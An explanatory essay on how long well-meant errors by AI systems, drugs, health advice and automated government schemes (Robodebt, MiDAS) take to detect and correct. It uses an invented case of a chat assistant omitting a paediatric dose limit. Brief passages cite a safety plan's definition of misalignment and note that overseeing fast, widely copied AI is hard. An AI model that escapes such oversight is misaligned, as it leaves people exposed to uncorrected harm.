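# Feedback delay, speed and scale in correcting well-meant AI errors

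## What does it take to correct a well-meant AI error?

Correcting an error in a medicine, a public service or an AI system means finding out that it does harm, stopping the harm, and remedying the harm already done. This takes time, and people keep getting hurt in the meantime. Doctors and public bodies with good intentions have sometimes needed years to find out that they were hurting the people they served. AI differs because one company may run a single model for hundreds of millions of people, so a mistake can appear in many places on the same day, and replacing the model may remove it from all of them.

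Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that many parents ask about medicines for their children. Some complain that the answers are too long to read at night with a crying child, so the company releases an update that shortens them. On the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), the shorter answers still give the right dose for the child's weight and the right gap of four hours, but some omit the limit of five doses in 24 hours. A parent who follows such an answer round the clock gives six. The sixth dose does no harm to most children, but it may be enough to injure the liver of a child who has a fever, eats little and gets six doses a day for several days. Over the following weeks, a few thousand parents receive the answer without the limit.

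### Harm without bad intent

A well-meant error is harm caused by a system, or by a change to it, whose makers meant it to help the people it harms. It involves no malice or deception. The missing line is an example, since the company only wanted to spare tired parents some reading. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the system to do harm. In deception, the system's output serves to mislead the people who rely on it or check it.

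*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, makes nearly the same distinctions. It groups risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. It defines a mistake as harm from an AI system that did not "know" its outputs would have bad consequences that the developer never intended. Its example is an AI system running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because the system lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment, where the system "knowingly" goes against the developer's intent, covers more than deception. It includes biases that a model picked up in training, even if the model hides nothing. A model that had learned to agree with parents' own guesses about doses might therefore count as misaligned under this plan and still be a case of well-meant error.

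An AI system can mean well and still make errors. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned assistant may also misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or fail to ask a question it should have asked. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. Christiano concedes that nobody quite knows how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. This difficulty is smaller for a well-meant error, because much of the question is what the people behind the system meant.

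In medicine, iatrogenic harm is harm caused by the treatment itself, such as a drug's side effect or an infection that a patient picks up during surgery. The term is also used more broadly for harm from any attempt to help. The dosing case fits this broader sense because some of the parents would have read the limit on the bottle if they had not asked the assistant.

The assistant so far only answers questions. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files or making purchases. An agent version of the assistant might set alarms on the parent's phone every four hours through the night and order another bottle when the first ran low. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge agents riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.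 Agents are also spreading, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), their makers generally lack standardised safety practices.

### From the first wrong answer to repair

The dosing error might unfold as follows. The dates, like the rest of the case, are invented, and are included to help define the terms.

| Day | What happens | The interval that ends here |
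|---|---|---|
| 0 | The update goes live; the first parent reads an answer without the daily limit | – |
| 9 | A hospital admits a child with a damaged liver | Latency of harm: 9 days |
| 37 | Hospitals and poison centres hold enough similar cases to point to the assistant | Gathering of evidence: 28 days |
| 58 | The company accepts that its update is the cause | Attribution delay: 21 days |
| 60 | The company decides to return to the old version | Time to decide: 2 days |
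| 66 | The last copy of the faulty version stops running | Time to take effect: 6 days |
| 66 onwards | The company traces parents and pays for treatment | Repair: no fixed end |

The first 58 days are the detection delay, from the first occurrence of the error until the responsible body recognises it. The next eight are the correction delay, from recognition until the fix is in effect everywhere. Almost nine-tenths of the 66 days pass before the company knows about the error, after which it acts quickly.

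Latency, the wait for the first visible harm, depends mostly on biology. Neither the parents nor the company can shorten the time a liver takes to fail, but the company can avoid the wait by looking for wrong answers instead of sick children, for instance by comparing a sample of answers with the printed label every day. Omissions are harder to catch this way because a reader has to know what should be there. They are also common. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test of medical AI with a randomised study of physicians working alongside it, found that AI advice could often do harm and that errors of omission accounted for most of this potential harm. Its discussion also raises the concern that as systems become more capable, people trust them more readily without checking (automation bias), and the remaining errors become harder to spot. If hospitals make the shift expected in the paper,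 from having clinicians review every output to having them only audit the system, the delay will grow.

Once children fall ill, someone has to gather evidence from several cases, because each doctor sees only one feverish child with an abnormal blood test, which a virus could explain. Doctors can shorten this stage by asking what the parent had read, and poison centres can help by pooling their records. The company has the conversations, which hospitals don't, and can search them or withhold them. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Regulators can require reports, but they face what their review calls an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects comes in slowly. If regulators act early, they may impose a useless or even harmful rule, but waiting for proof leaves people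 exposed.

Attribution is a separate step because evidence can exist for a long time before the responsible body accepts it. The company may blame the parents for not reading the bottle, or suspect some other app. It can also arrange beforehand for someone else to investigate whether its AI was at fault. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a ten-week trial that used such an arrangement. Some clinicians had an AI tool that commented on their decisions, and others did not. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them from the group with the tool. Reviewers independently examined each event to judge whether care had fallen short, how severe the event was, and whether the tool had contributed to the harm or could have reduced it. They found no case in which the tool had actively caused harm, and three in which it had failed to prevent harm.

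The form for a review like that includes the question of cause from the start, so nobody has to think of it later. The review still depends on someone filing a report, and 12 reports are too few to reveal a rare harm. Reviewers also need to distinguish carefully between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In the clinics, a clinician was making the decision anyway, so a silent tool left the patient roughly as well off as an ordinary consultation would have. The parents in the dosing case had no clinician, so the omission was itself the error, and a reviewer who classified it as "did not prevent harm" would have excused the company.

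The decision to fix the error is mainly the company's. In the dosing case the fix is easy, because engineers can replace the faulty version with the previous one, which is called a rollback. The decision takes longer if the update also brought improvements that users like, or if managers want to be certain before they admit fault. How fast the fix then takes effect depends on who runs the copies. A company that hosts the model on its own computers can replace it there within hours, but customers who built the faulty version into their own apps may take days. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are the hardest to fix because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot recall them after release. A rollback also doesn't correct a dosing schedule that a parent has already copied out and stuck to the fridge.

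A correction can also remove the error and still leave the patient unsafe. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested this on AI systems that work through clinical cases in steps. The researchers froze each case at the system's first error and continued it from there several times, changing only the feedback. A rejection with no clinical content did not repair errors. A structured correction with clinical content resolved 73.6% of them, and the same content in ordinary prose resolved 72.6%. Yet only 39.6% of the cases with a structured correction ended in safe recovery, meaning that the error was gone, the decision was at least defensible, and no new potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two checkpoints. In 21.4%, the system's corrected course led to a new potentially unsafe problem. The corrections themselves were seldom at fault. More often, the system misused a correction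 as the case moved on, for example by making claims that the newer evidence did not support. Correcting a system within a single case is very different from a company updating a product, but these results give a reason to keep checking after a fix.

Repair is the last stage and the easiest to forget, because by then the faulty answers have stopped. Someone has to find the parents, tell them about the sixth dose, get their children tested and pay for the damage. The company can do this quickly if it kept records that link conversations to people. If it deleted those records, perhaps to protect privacy, it may be unable to find the parents.

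### Wiener on criticism that comes too late

The worry that correction may come after the damage is older than modern AI. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, he attacks the popular assumption that machines can produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore interfere with a machine and change its policy at any time.

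Wiener grants that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but nothing guarantees that they will do so within the time the machine needs for its task. Even machines with no superior intelligence act far faster than people over a limited range. Understanding may therefore come long after the task is over, and human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener concludes that to ward off disaster, our understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as their performance. He compares the situation to driving, where the car may hit the wall before the driver can see it and brake.

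The article also separates two ways of losing control, which match the two halves of the table above. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but lack the information he needs to know when to use it. In the dosing case, the company had its rollback ready from the first day but lacked that information for 58 days.

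Four months later the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program at IBM had learned to beat him, replied in the same journal. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines have purposes of their own, but it doesn't address the argument about time. People put the shorter answers into the assistant, yet nobody noticed the missing line for weeks. Samuel's point about rules is also dated, because today's models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, as Bengio and colleagues explain.

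Wiener assumed that the danger comes from machines acting faster than people, which doesn't fit the dosing case very well. Each conversation is slow enough for a person to follow, and a parent has four hours between doses to question the advice. Criticism comes late because the harm is spread over thousands of homes and nobody can see more than one of them. Wiener's own nearest example is also slow. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. His loss grows with every day of delay, which brings the example close to a question of scale. But the factory has a single owner, who bears the whole loss and will eventually notice it.

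The article leaves open what happens when the same machine runs in a million places at once. The copies share their faults, so an error in one is probably an error in all. They also have a million users, any of whom might notice the error. For machines too fast to interrupt, Wiener recommends being quite sure of the purpose before starting them. That helps little here, because the company's purpose was fine but the shorter answers served it badly.

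### Two opposing expectations

The hopeful view is that scale makes AI errors quicker to correct than human ones. If a thousand doctors share a bad habit, somebody has to persuade all of them, whereas a company with one bad model only has to recognize the problem and replace the model. Many people might also complain to the company, since Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Shah and colleagues are also optimistic about mistakes. They argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering should work as well for AI mistakes as it has for human ones. They recommend more capable systems, no use where the stakes are extreme, automatic checks on a system's actions, and staged deployment, in which a small share of users gets a new version first. But their confidence concerns severe harm, which they define as harm large enough to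 hurt humanity significantly. A few dozen liver injuries fall far below that threshold, and many worse harms could too.

The opposite view is that AI systems will act and replicate too fast for correction to keep up. Some support for this comes from the same document, in which Shah and colleagues write that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is hard, especially at machine scale and speed. They also find it plausible that AI systems will come to automate AI research, which would leave people very little calendar time to notice problems and react. Correction is also harder when agents act before anyone checks, and when errors grow subtler as systems improve.

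The two sides could agree on nearly every fact about the dosing case and still expect different things from the next one. They differ over whether users can see that an answer harmed them, whether their complaints reach someone who can act, and whether a fix reaches every copy before most of the harm is done. Users would struggle to notice harm from a missing line in a medicine schedule, but they would easily notice a chatbot that suddenly started insulting them. If the hopeful view is right, AI errors should be detected much sooner than the years medicine has sometimes needed, even when the harm is hard to see. If speed and replication matter more, the harm may well grow even as delays shrink, because an error would affect so many more people each day.

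## How long did human institutions take to notice the harm they did?

Medicine has the best measurements of delay, because a drug has a launch date and often a recorded date for a warning or withdrawal. Most advice and public policies have neither. Measured delays for drugs range from a few months to several decades. Drugs do vary a lot, but much of this spread comes from researchers choosing different start and end points.

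### What the drug studies measured

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues tracked the safety of all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. They followed the medicines until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), they counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications as safety events. About a third of the medicines (32%) had at least one event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so doctors could usually keep prescribing the drug with a warning attached.

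A delay of about four years is not very surprising, given how little a regulator can know at the start. MDedge reported that most of the trials behind an FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so a rare or slow harm may not show until many more people take the drug. The median also leaves out problems that appeared after the follow-up period, which was only six or seven years for a medicine approved in 2010, and it excludes medicines without an event.

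*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 had a later safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. That is shorter than the median Downing's team found, but comparing the two is not a fair test of whether the FDA has become faster. This analysis also counted new entries in the "warnings and precautions" part of the label, which 33 of the drugs received and which Downing's team did not count. A broader definition of a safety action gives an earlier date.

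In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied prescription products that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects, almost all of them between 1953 and 2013. They identified the products from World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and the medical literature, then looked for the earliest published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal was six years, and for the middle half of the products it was between one and 15 years.

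In Europe, Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2018), in *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions*, measured a much shorter period, from the start of the formal review to the decision, for 18 medicines that regulators withdrew, revoked or suspended for safety reasons between July 2012 and December 2016. The median was 204.5 days, and the range was 93 to 756. By the time of the decision, the medicines had been on the market for a median of 36.5 years. Regulators reviewed meprobamate, an anxiety drug, in 202 days, but they suspended it 57 years after its first European authorisation. *Six-year review shows success of the EU signal management system*, the European Medicines Agency's account of its own work, reports a similar pace for a related step. After the agency confirmed a signal, meaning a suspicion worth investigating,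 its safety committee took a median of five months to recommend what to do.

| Who measured | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing's team, as reported by Medical Xpress | FDA approval | First safety event | 4.2 years |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | Launch | First published report of the reaction | 8 years |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | First published report | First withdrawal in any country | 6 years |
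| Onakpoya and colleagues | Launch | First withdrawal in any country | 18 years |
| Lane and colleagues | Start of formal review | Regulators' decision | 204.5 days |
| EMA | Confirmed signal | Committee's recommendation | 5 months |

(Eight and six do not add up to 18 because each median is the middle of its own list.)

Downing's measure comes closest to the detection delay, since it runs from the first day of general use to the day the regulator announces a problem. The six years in Onakpoya's study leave out the time before any doctor published a report, and they include time spent gathering more cases, arguing about the cause, and deciding to act. The European figures cover only the last stage, after regulators had taken a suspicion seriously enough to open a file, so the figure of 204.5 days understates by decades how long Europe takes to notice a harmful drug.

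### Whether the delays have shrunk

The first reports of harm from drugs now come sooner. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report was four years, half the figure for all 462 products. The time from first report to withdrawal has improved less clearly. The median was three years for drugs launched after 1960, but within that group Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent trend towards faster withdrawal, and drugs with an early first report were not withdrawn any faster after it. If anything, the data should understate delays for recent drugs, because the records end in 2013. A drug launched in 2000 could show a delay of 13 years at most, whereas one from 1960 could show 50. Still, the researchers note that from 1985 on, over 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole set. The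 system has probably improved since the 1950s, though not steadily, and mostly in how soon the first report appears.

Lane and colleagues found shorter reviews towards the end of their study period, after a change in European law that was meant to speed up decisions. With so few medicines, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.87).

Many drugs have stayed on sale for years after the first reported death. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) looked at 95 drugs for which deaths were cited as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, companies or regulators withdrew 38% within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed on sale for more than two years after it. The average delay was four years when patients had died at normal doses and 13 years when they had died from overdoses, perhaps because people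 are more likely to blame an overdose on the patient than on the drug.

Some of this waiting is reasonable. A first report is typically one doctor describing one patient, who may have died of something else, and pulling a useful drug on that basis would hurt other patients. The wait would be easier to defend if people had used it to find out more. The same study cites a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997, of which 52 had never been examined in detail.

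These delays also count only the time until the first country acted, and products often stayed on sale elsewhere. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole dates from 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. Regulators may have good reasons to disagree, for instance if a side effect is more common in some populations or the alternatives cost too much. But Onakpoya and colleagues found fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than on any other continent, and they point to weak monitoring there.

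### Advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts

Large averages can't explain why a particular delay lasted as long as it did, so it helps to examine single cases. One of the worst involved advice rather than a drug. For decades, books on baby care recommended putting infants to sleep on their fronts, which greatly raises the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. For *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) read 83 books and pamphlets available in the UK from 1940 to 2002 to trace what they recommended. They also pooled 40 studies in order of publication to find when researchers could first have known of the danger.

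An early warning came in 1944, when a New York pathologist, Abramson, noticed that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated lay face down, although most babies at the time slept on their backs. New York ran a campaign against front sleeping. A year later a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet. The oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet, so he rejected suffocation as the explanation for the deaths. He also objected that this explanation made parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended.

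The advice then shifted to front sleeping. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. Spock later argued that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of their heads. Many authors repeated these arguments, though nobody had tested whether front sleeping was safe.

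If we take the mid-1950s as the start of the error, gathering enough evidence took about 15 years. By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died with healthy babies from the same area. Nobody pooled their results at the time, but together they give odds of SIDS 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Froggatt, who ran the second study, doubted his own result because it held for the position in which babies usually slept but not for the position in which parents found them. Another researcher reported that 85% of SIDS victims in a large US study lay on their fronts, but claimed, without giving figures for healthy babies, that this was normal for the community.

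Nobody published a study of sleeping position and SIDS from 1970 to 1986, although several teams were collecting data. The last book to favour front sleeping dates from 1988, and the British government began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. The attribution delay, from sufficient evidence to official acceptance, was therefore about 21 years, the longest stage. Correction was quick by comparison, and SIDS rates fell by 50–70% in many countries after such campaigns. Books changed more gradually, however. Most of those from the early 1990s recommended the side or merely warned against the front, and they did not consistently recommend the back, which is slightly safer than the side, until 1995.

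One can object that this dating relies on hindsight, because it assumes the evidence became sufficient in 1970. Two studies with such a wide confidence interval are weak grounds for overturning standard advice, and doctors in 1970 did not routinely pool results. If the front is instead compared with every other position, the pooled result became statistically significant only in 1986. Using that date shortens the attribution delay to about five years and makes gathering evidence the longest stage, at around 30 years. Gilbert and colleagues answer that even a result too weak to change the advice should have led people to publish more studies sooner. This seems right, and it matters more than how the stages are labelled, because on either dating most of the delay fell in years when researchers had relevant data but had not published or combined them.

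Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice led to 11,000 extra SIDS deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, nearly 12 a week, and at least 50,000 in the USA, the rest of Europe, and Australasia. They call the estimate crude. It assumes that without the old advice, the SIDS rate in England and Wales would have matched the rate in the year after the campaign, which credits the whole fall in deaths to the new advice. At 12 deaths a week, the total from 1986 until the campaign would still be roughly 3,000.

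### Rofecoxib

The US company Merck sold rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, as an arthritis painkiller that was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it. It is a less clear example of a well-meant error than the sleeping advice, because sales had reached $2.5 billion in 2003 and Merck had a lot to lose if it found a problem.

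The first strong sign came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 patients in which those on rofecoxib had five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Because nobody took a placebo, the trial couldn't show whether rofecoxib was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. Merck's researchers and many others chose the explanation that naproxen was protective.

Peter Jüni and colleagues tested this reading in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), using the same method of adding up trials in order of date. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among the trials' 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that the drug should have come off the market several years earlier. They also pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen, which suggested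 that it lowers heart attack risk by about 14%, far too little to explain a fivefold difference.

Jüni's own data partly support Merck's argument that naproxen protected the heart. Two earlier pooled analyses from the company had found either no increase in cardiovascular risk or an increase only in comparison with naproxen. When Jüni and colleagues split their trials the same way, the risk of heart attack on Merck's drug was 2.93 times that on naproxen but only 1.04 times that on placebo, which seems to fit the argument. However, the placebo trials had so few heart attacks that the true figure could have been anywhere from a third to three times the risk on placebo, and the difference between the two comparisons could easily have been due to chance. When Merck withdrew the drug, it also said that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. Jüni and colleagues found about the same increase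 in trials shorter than six months, though again with too few heart attacks to be certain.

A later analysis avoided the naproxen problem by using only trials that compared the drug with placebo. Ross, who went on to work with Downing on the FDA study, pooled 30 such trials by the manufacturer, including unpublished ones, with 20,152 participants in total (Medical Xpress, 2009). The risk of a heart- or clot-related event or death was already trending upwards in December 2000, and the increase reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (P = 0.05) by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. By September 2004 the increase was 43%. This is well below Jüni's doubling, but Ross counted a broader set of events, so the figures aren't directly comparable. According to HealthDay, Ross and all the co-authors had consulted for people suing Merck. That is a reason for some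 caution, although the result agrees with Jüni's on the date.

Gathering enough evidence on rofecoxib therefore took under two years, or a little over two if only placebo trials count. Attribution took another three or four years and was again the longest stage. The correction took one decision by Merck, which withdrew the drug worldwide. A trial of 2,600 patients finally prompted the withdrawal, though it was not meant to settle the dispute. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* explains that the trial tested whether the drug stopped growths from coming back in the large bowel, and that an interim analysis found almost twice as many cardiovascular events on rofecoxib as on placebo. Neither Merck nor the regulators had kept a running total of results from the trials they already had.

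### Many people making the same mistake

Like AI errors, human errors can harm people far beyond the reach of one bad doctor or hospital, as the sleeping advice did. Millions of parents put their babies to bed in their own homes, and the doctors and nurses who advised them also worked separately. Yet they made the same mistake in the same decades because they had learned it from the same few places. Spock's new edition could change what a great many families did without the families talking to each other.

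The studies that Gilbert and colleagues collected show how far front sleeping spread among healthy babies. In a London study, about 11% slept on their fronts around 1960. The share was 58% in the Avon area of England in the late 1980s and 72% in a large American study from 1978–79, but only 6% in Hong Kong in 1986–87. These are local samples, not national surveys, but differences this large are hard to explain by parents each working out what suited their own baby.

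Throughout the period when some books recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, others preferred the side or back, and one author warned in 1966 that front sleeping was an "American fashion" with a real danger of suffocation. This disagreement unintentionally helped researchers, who could discover the risk of front sleeping only because enough babies still slept in other positions for comparison. If every family had followed the same advice, even a perfect study within one country would have had no comparison group.

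The harm from widely followed advice can also be hard to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to be at lower risk already. While front sleeping was recommended, babies placed on their backs were more likely to come from poor families or to be at higher risk of SIDS for other reasons, which made back sleeping look more dangerous than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. The odds of SIDS were 2.95 times as high on the front as on the back in studies from before the advice changed, and 6.91 times as high in later studies, because by then the families who ignored the advice were the ones using the front. Gilbert and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as biased reports from bereaved parents, or studies that went unpublished because they found harm in the position recommended at the time. But if the healthy-adopter explanation is even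 partly right, the harm was hardest to measure when the most families were following the advice.

Rofecoxib use also spread through a few shared sources. Doctors made separate decisions for each patient, but they all relied on the same trials and much the same interpretation of them. The premise that few people act at once is therefore wrong for the most damaging cases here. Many people acted on a few sources, which is closer to many users relying on a single AI model than the usual contrast suggests. This concentration also made the error easier to correct once someone had recognised it, because one campaign or withdrawal could reach nearly everyone. Errors that doctors make independently may be smaller, but changing a single source would not correct them.

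### Harms that never got a date

This record includes only harms that somebody eventually found. An undiscovered harm has no detection date, so it can't be included in a median, and the true delays are longer than the measured ones by an unknown amount. Downing's study at least started with every new medicine, not only the harmful ones. But the 68% without a safety event include both safe medicines and medicines whose harm nobody has linked to them, and the data can't separate the two.

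There is reason to think the missing group is not tiny. Lane and colleagues cite suggestions that doctors and patients report fewer than 10% of adverse reactions. The harm from the sleeping advice came to light partly because the effect was so large. Gilbert and colleagues warn that if the effect had been smaller, uptake of the advice by low-risk families could have hidden the harm completely. Conversely, some drugs withdrawn on the basis of a few case reports may have done more good than harm, and these studies would still count them as detected harms.

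A count of drug withdrawals can change with its end date, even for old drugs. By 2010, fusafungine, a treatment for throat and nose infections, had been on the European market for 47 years without an EU-wide withdrawal. Regulators revoked its authorisation in 2016 because of allergic reactions, which a count ending in 2010 would have missed.

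## Why did earlier automated decision systems go uncorrected for years?

Doctors took years to notice some harms partly because no single patient or parent could see them. Someone who gets a letter demanding money they don't owe can see the error the same day, but two government computer systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, sent out wrong demands or accusations on a huge scale and still ran for years. Unlike today's AI models, both systems followed rules that people had written, but they applied those rules far faster than clerks could.

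### Robodebt

Australia reduces a person's benefits in any fortnight when they earn above a certain amount, so the law requires the government to look at actual income for each fortnight. The tax office only has the income that employers report, often as one sum for the whole year. Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, spread the reported income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

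Suppose someone earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the year's other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives them an income of A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. If an income of A$500 reduces the benefit by A$200 (an invented figure), they seem to owe A$2,600. The method works for people with steady pay, but many people claim benefits because their pay varies.

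The Department of Human Services used to review about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, according to the overview from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. After the full launch in September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week and applied averaging to anyone who did not reply or could not explain the difference.

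The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. Pilots began that April. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in early 2016 a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor raised concerns with her supervisor about the debts that averaging would create. By that December the media were widely reporting false debts, and the main body representing welfare organisations had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging.

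The scheme continued for almost three more years. In January 2017 the head of the department told staff that nothing had changed in how it calculated debts, and Taylor wrote back that she was being misled, according to The Canberra Times. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the system's rules reflected the law. Officials had given him a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and ministers cited his report against critics. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that averaging was unlawful, but nobody had it finalised. The government consulted its Solicitor-General only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General advised that September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and the minister announced the end of the practice on 19 November.

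By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Every debt based on averaging alone was legally invalid, but it is hard to give a single error rate because an unknown number of these people really had been overpaid.

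The government had refunded A$707.9 million by June 2021, when the court approved a further A$112 million in settlement. The inquiry then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. A Federal Court of Australia judge approved up to A$548.5 million more in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), with the last payments expected in July 2028. Refunding and compensating people will therefore have taken about twice as long as the scheme ran.

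### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on new claims in October 2013. A state lawyer disclosed in a hearing that the system also searched claims from the previous six years for fraud, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

MiDAS used nearly the same shortcut as Robodebt. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a worker's income for a quarter over every week of that quarter, even if the worker had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. If the result didn't match the claim, the system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, due within ten days. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of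 a later appeal ruling. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that also point to a failure in importing data, so the system often accused people without the information it needed.

The state auditor found in 2016 that only 8% of the fraud findings people appealed were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so this doesn't give the error rate for everyone, but such a low rate should have prompted someone to check. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in August 2015, the year claimants filed a class action. A state review did not become public until December 2016. It found that 93% of the computer's fraud findings it had examined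 were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) put the number of cases examined at 22,427.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers more cases and gives a somewhat lower rate. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator. Human review seems to have helped, although the investigators may have received different cases, and they still got nearly half of them wrong. The agency adds that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so the 85% is a rate of false accusations rather than false debts. The distinction mattered a lot to the accused because fraud carried penalties of 400%.

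| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilots in April 2015, full launch in September 2016 | October 2013 |
| First warning or challenge | Legal advice in late 2014 | Claimants' appeals; class action in 2015 |
| Official admission | November 2019 | December 2016 |
| End | November 2019 | August 2015, for decisions by computer alone |
| People | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | 49,910 accused of fraud, not all wrongly |
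| Error rate | All debts based only on averaging were invalid | 85% of computer-only findings reversed |
| Repayment | About A$751 million in refunds promised, plus two settlements; payments until 2028 | Over $20.8 million in refunds; class action settled for $20 million |

The Michigan settlement came only after the state's Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that the workers could sue for damages. The court ruled in July 2022, nearly nine years after MiDAS started. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number who could sue at about 40,000.

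### Where the complaints went

Both systems counted a failure to respond as evidence against the person. Robodebt's pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact after a letter. The others often didn't because the department was writing to an old address. Those who did respond had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, because the savings depended on people using a website instead of talking to staff. In Michigan, the District Court later held that the notices did not adequately tell people that they were being accused of fraud.

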